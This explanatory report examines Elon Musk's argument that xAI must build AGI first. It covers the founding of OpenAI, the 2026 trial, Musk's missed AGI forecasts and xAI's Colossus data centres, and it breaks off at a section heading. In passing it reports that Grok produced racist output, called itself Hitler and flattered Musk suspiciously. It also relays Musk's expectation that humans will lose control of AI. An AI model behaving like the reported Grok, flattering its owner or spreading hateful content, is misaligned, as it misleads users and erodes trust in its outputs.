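# Elon Musk and xAI's claims to reach AGI first

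## Why does Musk say he has to build AGI first?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, is one of a handful of people racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work. He has warned for more than a decade that AGI could wipe out humanity. He also thinks that nobody can stop it, that people will probably lose control of it, and that his own company therefore has to build it first. His explanation of how these views fit together starts with a 2015 quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google.

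Musk co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 and left its board in February 2018. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, which makes the Grok AI models. SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion in stock in early February 2026, according to The Information, and renamed it SpaceXAI that July.

AGI has no agreed threshold, and Musk's own has varied. When xAI launched, Fortune (2023) described AGI as a machine that can perform any task a human can. Musk has sometimes meant an AI smarter than the smartest person, and sometimes one that can do whatever a person with a computer can do. By 2026 he was talking mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks all of humanity combined. These definitions are very different, so a forecast from Musk means little unless we know which one he was using.

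### The quarrel with Page

Musk gave his account under oath in April 2026, in federal court in Oakland, where he was suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Roytburg (2026) reports his testimony in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page predicted to Musk that AI would bring utopia, and Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously. Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine so long as the AI survived, in the version quoted in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who puts his own species ahead of digital minds. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

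Google's position made Page's attitude frightening. The company had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before, and Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In his telling, a man who was not very concerned about human extinction was on course to build AGI with no serious competitor. Musk asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and decided it was an open-source nonprofit. He recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers, to lead the science, and he said Page never spoke to him again.

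Musk drew a broad conclusion from this, arguing on the stand that humanity could avoid AI "killing us all" only if nobody with a profit motive got hold of it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that xAI is itself a for-profit company. He did not have to elaborate, because SpaceX was in the quiet period that US securities rules impose before a share listing.

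### What the emails show

The founders' correspondence from those years is now largely public through the court case and OpenAI's blog posts. It is better evidence than testimony because nobody writing in 2015 was expecting a lawsuit. But the published messages are a selection, and OpenAI chose some of them while Musk was suing it.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails that strongly support Musk's account of his fear of Google. In November 2015 he insisted on announcing a funding commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not, and ended up giving about $38 million. On launch day, with DeepMind reportedly preparing huge counteroffers to break up the new team, he told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous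 margin". Two months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He put the chance of DeepMind succeeding within two or three years at more than 10 per cent.

The part about the insult looks more like a simplification made for court. The first written proposal in the archive came from Altman, who told Musk on 25 May 2015 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that the answer was almost definitely no. If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The scene with Page may still have happened and affected Musk. But Altman's email already argued that AI is inevitable, so the right people have to build it before the wrong ones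 do. Musk makes the same argument today, though he now counts OpenAI among the wrong people.

Musk was not firmly attached to the nonprofit form either. Three weeks before OpenAI's launch, he told Altman that the structure did not seem optimal and that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

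By July 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk that hardware speed limited breakthroughs and that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. No charity was likely to raise that much, so Musk and the others agreed that the next step had to be a for-profit company, but then argued over who would run it. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and had his wealth manager register a company for the purpose. Musk's email of 13 September 2017 is a little milder than "absolute control". He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, and he outlined a board of perhaps sixteen people on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

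Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote to say that they had made a mistake. They said Musk claimed not to want control of the final AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that control mattered a great deal to him. He had told them that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. He had also assured them that they could always walk out. They answered that this would give them little protection once the company was close to AGI, because by then the company would matter more than any individual in it. They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for that reason they thought it a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

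This argument is strong because it concerns what the structure would let Musk do if he changed his mind, so it does not depend on his being a bad man. It would apply just as well to Altman, whose motives the same email also questioned. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He wrote that they could either go and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would not fund it further without a firm commitment from them to stay. Altman wrote back that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm eighteen months later.

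OpenAI says that Musk then proposed making it part of Tesla, with a starting budget of $1 billion, and that its staff did not want to work there. He again cited Google as the reason. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that without immediate and dramatic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance", and that the only remedies he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, perhaps both. He resigned from OpenAI the next month. In December 2018 he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind was 0 per cent.

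A later post, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), claims that Musk talked during the 2017 negotiations about his children controlling AGI. The post cites no document for this, so the claim rests on the recollection of the people he was suing. The post also reprints journal entries by Brockman that reflect badly on OpenAI. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company, but without him. He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit, and rejected it to avoid deceiving him.

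Musk's fear of DeepMind was real, and so was his wish for control. He may well have seen no conflict between the two, though his co-founders did. If he thought the danger was that the wrong man would get AGI, he could conclude that the right man needed firm control of it.

### The verdict that left the question open

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission and enriched themselves. Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) reports his objection that a for-profit arm must not outgrow the nonprofit it was meant to help. He did not deny at trial that such an arm could be legitimate. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that what Musk cared about was "Elon Musk being on top".

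On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had filed his claims against OpenAI too late under the statute of limitations. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form and did not rule on the allegations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) noted. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling from that court had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026.

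### From a pause to a race

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. OpenAI's timeline dates the start of xAI to the same month. When he presented the company that July, he said that AGI was inevitable and that he wanted to take part because spectators do not get to decide the outcome. He also said that a "unipolar" future, in which one company monopolises AI, would be undesirable. At that stage he was arguing for being one of several serious builders, roughly as he had argued for OpenAI.

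By 2026 Musk had given up on stopping AI. In July he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, that people were unlikely to be in charge in ten years, for much the same reason that chimpanzees are not in charge now. She reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. He answered that the risk was "not zero", but that he had decided to look on the bright side. Even if there were a stop button, he said, "we probably shouldn't press it", since the likeliest outcome was abundance for everyone. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he also admits that his earlier attempt to fix the problem made it worse by his own standards. He created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, some of its people left to found Anthropic, and the whole field sped up. He said that everything seemed to lead to acceleration, so one could be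 sad about it "or join the club".

Musk also has a personal motive. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk wanted to be there to see AI arrive, however it turned out.

In August 2026, at his first staff meeting at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought, Musk told employees that AI models would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. This is a stronger claim than saying that SpaceX had to be among the companies building it. The Information reported his remarks in paraphrase, and Gizmodo and others relayed its report. The paraphrase may leave out a step in his argument.

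Without that step, the argument does look broken. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, a piece for the news site Futurism, Landymore (2026) asks why it matters who builds AI first if nobody will be able to control it. Someone who builds nuclear weapons can at least claim to deter others from using theirs, but Musk, on Landymore's reading, expects armageddon anyway and wants the biggest bomb before it comes. Landymore adds that Musk did not even argue, as Anthropic does, that his company could be trusted to build AI more safely than its rivals.

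The best reply is to separate control from influence, as Musk himself had done at the trial in April. He compared advanced AI to a very smart child, whose parents cannot control it once it has grown up but can instil honesty, integrity and goodness while it is young. If AI works like that, someone can expect to lose control of it and still care a great deal about who builds it first, because the first builder shapes its character.

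Since 2023, Musk has said that the safest AI is a "maximally truth-seeking" one. He argues that an AI that wants above all to understand the universe would not want to wipe out humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He also says that teaching an AI to lie, for instance to satisfy political sensitivities, is dangerous.

This makes the argument coherent, but only under some large assumptions. One is that a developer can give a system chosen values and that the system will keep them once it is far smarter than its makers. An AI company would have to do this without the shared human nature that helps parents so much in passing values on to their children. xAI's record is not encouraging either. Landymore lists episodes in which Grok spouted racist views, called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler and praised Musk to a suspicious degree, all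 while the systems were still weak enough for the company to correct.

Seeking truth also does not by itself make an AI safe. A system can learn everything about people and still not care what happens to them. It can also find people interesting and still harm them, just as entomologists kill many of the beetles that fascinate them. Musk's argument requires the AI to value human lives as well as facts about them, and curiosity alone would not make it do so.

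The reply also depends on the first AGI staying ahead, or at least setting the pattern for those that follow. Otherwise the advantage of going first disappears when a rival's AGI with different values arrives some months later. Musk's own assessments give reason to doubt that a lead would last. In 2018 he thought Google's was close to unassailable, but in 2026 he named Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, as the leader. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he also suggests giving the leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, a week or two to inspect each other's models before release. If competitors can "keep each other honest" in this way, it matters less which of them comes first.

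Finally, someone has to choose the values, and the email Sutskever and Brockman wrote in September 2017 applies more strongly now than it did then. At the time, Musk said a quarter of the influence on a sixteen-person board was the minimum he would be comfortable with. He now holds more than 80 per cent of the voting shares in SpaceX, which owns his AI company. He told The Economist that he needs them to make sure SpaceX gets to Mars.

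## What has Musk predicted, and did it come true?

AGI has not arrived when Musk said it would. His forecasts from April and May 2024 clearly failed. One from November 2023 expired on 29 November 2026 and came close enough to coming true that the outcome is debatable. Several statements that pointed to 2026 have a few weeks left, and the others are still open.

| Date made | What Musk said | What he meant by it | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
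|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | "less than three years" | Smarter than the smartest human: novels as good as J. K. Rowling's, new physics or new technology | 29 November 2026 | Missed, unless one of the examples is enough |
| 8 April 2024 | "probably around the end of next year"; also "within two years" | Smarter than any one human | End of 2025, or April 2026 | Missed |
| 8 April 2024 | "probably five years away" | Smarter than all humans working together with computers | April 2029 | Open |
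| May 2024 | "Next year" | AGI, undefined | End of 2025 | Missed |
| August and September 2025 | Grok 5 has "a shot", then "a chance" | "True AGI", undefined | Grok 5's release | Untested, as Grok 5 is not out |
| 18 October 2025 | Grok 5 has a 10% chance, "and rising" | Able to do anything a human with a computer can do | Grok 5's release | Untested |
| December 2025 | xAI could get there within a couple of years, maybe in 2026 | AGI, undefined | End of 2026 at the earliest | Not yet |
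| January 2026 | AI could pass any human by the end of the year | Smarter than any human | End of 2026 at the earliest | Not yet |
| March 2026 | Reportedly agreed with a forecast of AGI by the end of the year | AGI, undefined | End of 2026 | Not yet |
| July 2026 | About five years | Smarter than all humans combined | Mid-2031 | Open |
| 31 August 2026 | "by the end of next year" | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
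| September 2026 | End of 2027, "or maybe 2028, at the latest" | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2028 | Open |

### How the dates moved

At first, Musk's predicted dates moved closer. In 2017, he responded to a study's forecast that AI would outperform people at everything by 2060, saying it would happen around 2030 to 2040 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). In 2022, he told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely be here by 2029.

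Musk made his next forecast at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 29 November 2023 (Meyer, 2023, *Elon Musk admits X is on death row*). Andrew Ross Sorkin reminded him that he had admitted to overstating how quickly things would happen, then asked how soon AGI would come. Musk answered "less than three years", according to Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview*. Four months later he brought the date forward again. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes him giving a wider range in the same conversation, "probably next year, within two years". In May 2024 Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, asked him on X how long until AGI, and Musk replied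 only "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

After that, Musk's predicted dates got later. At Davos in January 2026 he gave the end of 2026, a year later than his earlier prediction of the end of 2025, though Mehta describes this as a further shortening of his timeline.

In between, Musk focused his predictions on Grok 5. On 21 August 2025 he wrote that it had "a shot at being true AGI", a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *'The Holy Grail of AI?'* (2025). On 17 September he wrote that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5 and that he had never thought so before, although he had posted much the same thing four weeks earlier. The Independent presented this chance as a certainty in its headline, *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI* (2025). On 18 October Musk put the chance at 10%, according to TeslaMagz's *Elon Musk says grok 5 has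 a 10% chance of achieving AGI* (2025).

The December 2025 forecast comes from an xAI staff meeting, which Business Insider reported and Gizmodo relayed. The March 2026 entry is the weakest in the table because its source does not quote Musk. Bojan Tunguz, an X user, wrote that he expected full AGI by the end of the year, and Musk replied. Калак (2026), in *New high-profile prediction from Ilon Musk*, presents that reply as Musk's own prediction without quoting it. That month Musk also said that Tesla would be "one of the companies" to reach AGI first. Molla (2026) notes in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* that this was his most explicit claim for Tesla, and that he had usually talked about xAI instead.

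In many of his forecasts, Musk doesn't say who will build AGI. Those from November 2023, April 2024 and August 2026 are about AI in general, so they could all come true even if another company builds AGI before xAI.

### Two years' slippage in 29 months

In April 2024 Musk expected AI to surpass any one human around the end of 2025, about 21 months away. On 31 August 2026 he expected AI to be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027, 16 months away. In the 29 months between the two statements, the predicted date slipped by 24 months, so it came only five months closer. At that rate the remaining 16 months would take nearly eight years, until 2034. Two data points are far too few for a real forecast, but they show that Musk's stated deadlines are a poor guide to the actual wait.

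His longer-range forecast has slipped even more. In April 2024, Gizmodo quoted him as saying that AI smarter than all humans working together, with computers to help them, was "probably five years away". In July 2026 he again said about five years, so the predicted date had moved back by the full 27 months that had passed. The headline of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, leaves out the word "combined", so it looks as if he had pushed ordinary AGI back to 2031.

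Musk's October 2025 post about "three to five years" is similarly confusing. In it, he defined AGI as able to do anything a human with a computer can do, but not smarter than all humans and computers combined. The three to five years probably refer to AI becoming smarter than all humans and computers combined, which fits what he said about combined intelligence in 2024 and 2026. If he had meant AGI itself, he would have been predicting it for 2028 to 2030, only two months before he told his staff that it might come in 2026.

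Since the spring of 2024, Musk has kept predicting that AGI is one to two years away. When a predicted date moves back almost as fast as time passes, the forecaster is usually not learning from his misses. New evidence should sometimes move the date closer and sometimes push it back, so a forecaster who keeps having to push it back should start allowing more time. Musk has not done so, which suggests that his predictions reflect a feeling that AGI is near more than an estimate of the work left.

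An honest forecaster could produce the same pattern. Suppose AGI needs one more breakthrough, which is equally likely to come in any given month. The expected wait then stays the same until the breakthrough happens, so the forecaster would predict the same wait every year. But someone who believed this would give a wide range of dates, whereas Musk has mostly named a single year. They would also predict a somewhat longer wait after each disappointment.

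The forecasts are only partly comparable because their definitions differ. The August 2026 forecast explicitly excludes physical work, which makes it easier to meet if the 2024 version included it. But being superhuman at *anything* digital is a stricter test than being smarter than any one human, because no single human is good at everything one can do with a computer. If the newer target is harder overall, that explains some of the 24-month difference, and Musk's timeline for the original target has slipped by less than 24 months.

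### The 10 per cent forecast

Musk gave Grok 5 a 10 per cent chance of being AGI. If it comes out and falls short, that won't refute him, because he thought that result was nine times as likely as success. Testing whether his 10 per cent estimates are accurate would take a few dozen of them, and about one in ten should come true.

The words "and rising" are harder to defend. If Musk already expected to raise his estimate, he should have raised it immediately, because a probability should include everything one expects to learn. He may only have meant that his estimate had risen up to that point.

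The forecasts of April and May 2024 can't be excused in the same way, because "probably" means more likely than not and "next year" leaves no leeway. Still, they count as roughly one mistake rather than two or three, since Musk made them within weeks of each other and presumably for the same reasons.

### Was the hardware growing that fast?

To justify his date, Musk told Tangen that the AI hardware coming online was growing at least tenfold a year, "if not every 6 to nine months", and then settled on at least tenfold every nine months. He also cited many software breakthroughs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, quoted the whole passage the next day in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

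Tenfold growth in nine months compounds to about 21-fold in a year (10 to the power of 12/9), and tenfold growth in six months compounds to a hundredfold. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it has doubled about every nine months. Over the 21 months Musk gave AI to overtake any human, tenfold growth every nine months would multiply that computing power about 200 times, while Epoch's rate would multiply it about five times.

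He had some excuse for overestimating growth, since Epoch puts it at roughly sixfold in 2023, the last full year before April 2024. Predicting tenfold growth a year would have been a forgivable exaggeration, but he assumed that growth would speed up, and it slowed down.

If Musk's date had really depended on this premise, he should have pushed it back a long way when the premise failed. On 1 September 2026 he told a G20 meeting by video link that AI chip output was growing by 40 to 50 per cent a year, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (凤凰网, 2026). That is far slower than the growth he called insane in 2024, though the two measures are not quite the same, since each generation of chips is also faster than the last. Yet he concluded from it that AI would do all digital work by the end of 2027, an even more impatient prediction than before.

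AI is plausibly much closer to the goal now, so less growth is needed to get there. If so, the timing depends mostly on progress in the models themselves, and hardware growth was never a good reason to predict a particular year. Musk also said in April 2024 that the supply of electricity was holding AI back, and at the G20 he predicted that in 2027 AI chips would have at least 15 gigawatts less power than they needed, a gap about equal to the output of fifteen large nuclear reactors.

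### How far AI has come by his own definition

Musk's October 2025 definition is the most useful for judging him, because people can test whether an AI can do what a human with a computer can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), published the same month, introduced a benchmark that comes fairly close to such a test. It gives AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture and video animation. The score is the share of projects on which judges found the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

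The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3 per cent. The best AI in public use therefore still falls short on nearly six projects in ten, and it is not AGI by Musk's definition. But the score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, so looking only at the missed 2025 deadline would give a very misleading idea of progress.

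No single freelancer could do all of these projects either. If AGI only had to match one versatile desk worker, today's best models might already qualify. Musk's wording is stricter, since "anything" includes the work of every specialist.

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond what Musk asked for. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. But AI of the same generation can still botch an animation that a competent freelancer would deliver on time.

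This unevenness makes the November 2023 forecast hard to score. Musk gave three examples joined by "or": a novel as good as Rowling's, new physics or new technology. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that a quantum theory of the kind physicists use for the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. Putting known physics on a firmer footing is not quite discovering new physics, but few people in 2023 would have expected even that within three years. If one achievement of this kind is enough, Musk can claim he was right, a month before his deadline. But he had just set the bar at "smarter than the smartest human at anything", which most naturally means everything. On that reading he was wrong, though closer than his critics would have guessed at the time.

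### Marcus's case against him

Marcus has offered several times to bet against Musk's AGI predictions. In 2022 he and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa offered to bet $500,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In April 2024 Marcus offered $1 million against Musk's new date, and Damion Hankejh, an investor, offered to raise it to $10 million. In 2026 Marcus offered $1 million again. He says Musk did not respond to either million-dollar offer.

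Musk would have lost the 2024 bet. His silence is weak evidence that he doubted himself, because even $10 million is trivial to him and he had little to gain by accepting. The 2022 bet would still be open, and Marcus's side looks much riskier now than it did then.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus quotes the April 2024 forecast as if it were new, apologises for the mix-up, and then gives the one from 31 August 2026. He argues that Musk has quietly replaced 2025 with 2027 and that journalists keep reporting each new date without mentioning the old ones. He also alleges that the errors are always of the kind that raises Musk's share prices.

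Some of the record fits this charge. Musk promoted Tesla, a listed company, as a future AGI builder while he was trying to get investors to see it as an AI and robotics company. At the December 2025 staff meeting, he also talked about xAI raising $20 billion to $30 billion a year. But his 2023 and 2024 forecasts did not favour his own companies, and 10 per cent is an oddly low probability for a salesman to give his own product. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether Musk is a salesman or a sincere optimist, because both would consistently predict AGI too early. In either case, it is sensible to add some years to his dates.

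Marcus wrote that AI had solved approximately zero of the ten challenges he set for it at the end of 2024. His examples of what machines still could not do, writing Pulitzer-worthy novels and not making things up, are fair. But OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution six days later, and an account of AI in 2026 that covers only its failures is at least as misleading as Musk's.

### Right direction, wrong date

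The best case for Musk starts with his 2017 forecast that AI would match humans at everything between 2030 and 2040, which disputed a study that put the date around 2060. If AI reaches that level by 2030, the study will have been wrong by three decades, and Musk's 2022 guess of 2029 will have been very close. Even his worst forecast, the end of 2025, would be off by only about five years. Someone who prepared for AGI on Musk's schedule would have been early, which is in most respects better than being decades late.

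This counts in his favour and against people who treated his missed dates as proof that nothing was coming. It is much weaker evidence for his claim that xAI could be first, because many people in the field, including all of his main competitors, also expected AGI soon.

In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. Gizmodo has compiled a list of his failed predictions and broken promises. In June 2026 Molla reported that Tesla's purpose-built robotaxis, the Cybercabs, were piling up and not yet picking up passengers. Musk was right that cars would drive themselves, but Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was the first to open a fully driverless taxi service to the American public, in Phoenix in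 2020.

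## Does the Colossus build-out put xAI ahead?

Musk's data centres are a better argument for xAI than his forecasts. The argument is that more computing power ("compute") makes AI models better and xAI adds it faster than anyone else, so xAI will overtake its rivals. SpaceX told investors in the prospectus for its share listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), from the outside research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted that xAI would overtake most of its rivals on compute and said it might have a chance of reaching AGI first.

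xAI does build very fast. It is much less clear that this puts its models ahead, partly because other companies now use so many of its machines.

### A factory in Memphis

Building a new data centre and connecting it to the grid usually takes years. xAI avoided both delays at Colossus 1, its first large site. It took over a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and when utilities said that power would take years, it brought in gas turbines on trailers. Thousands of chips training one model start and pause together, which makes their demand for power swing sharply, so xAI used Tesla batteries to help steady the supply. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, describes how xAI later removed many of the turbines as grid power arrived. xAI also wired the chips together as one large cluster so that all of them could work on a single model.

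xAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site, and the first 100,000 H100-equivalents to 2 September. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit that allows comparison between sites with different chips.) That makes 131 days, so xAI's figure is about right. The site reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 and 276,000 that July.

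The second site, Colossus 2, went up almost as quickly. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025, next to a warehouse that xAI bought in Memphis. By late August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted enough chillers there to cool about 200 megawatts. They noted that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build what xAI had built in six.

### Measuring a data centre from space

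Companies have a reason to exaggerate the size of their data centres, but they can't easily hide the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to be removed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that Epoch's researchers identify and measure the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, then work out how much power the site can use. They estimate the computing capacity from the power and the type of chip, and check the result against permits and company documents.

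Epoch AI warns that true cooling capacity could be double its estimate or half of it, depending on how fast the fans run. But its estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had another figure for comparison.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as a gigawatt cluster (1,000 megawatts). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had 239 megawatts available for its computing equipment that month. Even if the true figure were twice that, the site would have been far short of a gigawatt. The prospectus supports Epoch's estimate. It puts the first cluster of chips at about 210 megawatts and the second at 220, and Epoch thinks the second came online only around April.

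Musk's claim to have reached a gigawatt was about five months premature. By mid-June, Epoch estimated that the site had 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. With cooling and other overheads, the whole site would have used more than a gigawatt. This estimate relies partly on SpaceX's description of its next phase, but the visible cooling equipment and turbines also suggest 850 to 900 megawatts. xAI had projected that it would reach a gigawatt 12 months after starting construction. It took about 15, which is still close to the fastest in the industry.

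### The biggest site, for now

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 first among operating sites. But the record has changed hands seven times since Colossus 1 took it, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders.

| Took the lead | Site | Used by | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI (now Anthropic) | 100,000 |
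| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June or July 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,110,000 |

Colossus 2's lead over the next-largest sites is probably small by now. Epoch projected that Meta's Prometheus would reach about a million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would reach about the same in November. Colossus 2's lead should grow again in early 2027, when Epoch expects a third building to bring the site to 1.82 million H100-equivalents and 1,531 megawatts. A Google site would pass it that October with about 2 million.

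The size of a company's largest site is also a poor measure of its total compute. Google spreads its capacity over many sites, and the fourteen already running in Epoch's data had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of June, compared with about 1.4 million for Colossus 1 and 2 together. xAI was probably not ahead of Google in total compute even before it rented any out. A single giant cluster helps if a company needs all its chips in one place to train a model, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues singled out Google for its mastery of training across several data centres.

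Extra compute also helps less than SpaceX's wording suggests. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly but slowly as training compute grows. At the measured exponent of about 0.05, doubling the compute cuts the error by only 3 or 4 per cent. Small cuts in error can bring large gains in ability, which is why all the leading companies keep building. But a rival with better data or training methods can easily overcome a compute lead of 10 or even 50 per cent.

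### Power from the other side of the state line

xAI's neighbours bear part of the cost of its speed. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and can aggravate asthma. Colossus 1 had permits for 15 turbines, but at the peak aerial photographs showed 35. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI had run turbines in violation of federal law.

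For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former power station. Mississippi's environmental regulator exempts mobile turbines from permits for up to a year, and it counts these as mobile because they sit on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law treats them as stationary because they cannot move under their own power. In April 2026 the center, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the environmental law group Earthjustice sued, alleging that xAI was running an unpermitted "personal power plant". They believed there were 33 turbines, but the regulator then confirmed 46. In mid-May Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts.

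In March the regulator had approved 41 permanent generators, a separate set that xAI had not installed by mid-May. The center appealed that permit too. In mid-May the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction to shut down the turbines, and xAI answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. Epoch still listed Colossus 2 as operational in August, so the site had evidently not lost power by then. No ruling on the injunction request had come to light by early December.

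xAI's answer is probably true, and it shows how exposed the company is. Cleanview found that Colossus 2 had no grid power at all in May, so a court that stopped the turbines could stop most of xAI's computing. SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that injunctions or revoked permits could harm the AI business. It is nevertheless spending a further $2.8 billion on turbines over three years, according to The Decoder.

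Musk's long-term answer to the power shortage is SpaceX's plan to put AI chips on solar-powered satellites. In orbit, the sun shines almost all the time, and a panel can generate more than five times as much energy as on the ground. SpaceX wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, roughly a hundred times the IT power of Colossus 2, and expects to start as early as 2028. The plan depends on Starship, a rocket that had not yet carried a payload to orbit when SpaceX filed its prospectus in June. The chips would also be harder to cool, because a satellite in a vacuum can only radiate its heat away. SpaceX suggests using the satellites to run finished models, so at first they would add little to training new ones. If AGI arrives by 2028, as Musk predicts, the satellites will come too late to determine who builds it.

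### Who uses the machines?

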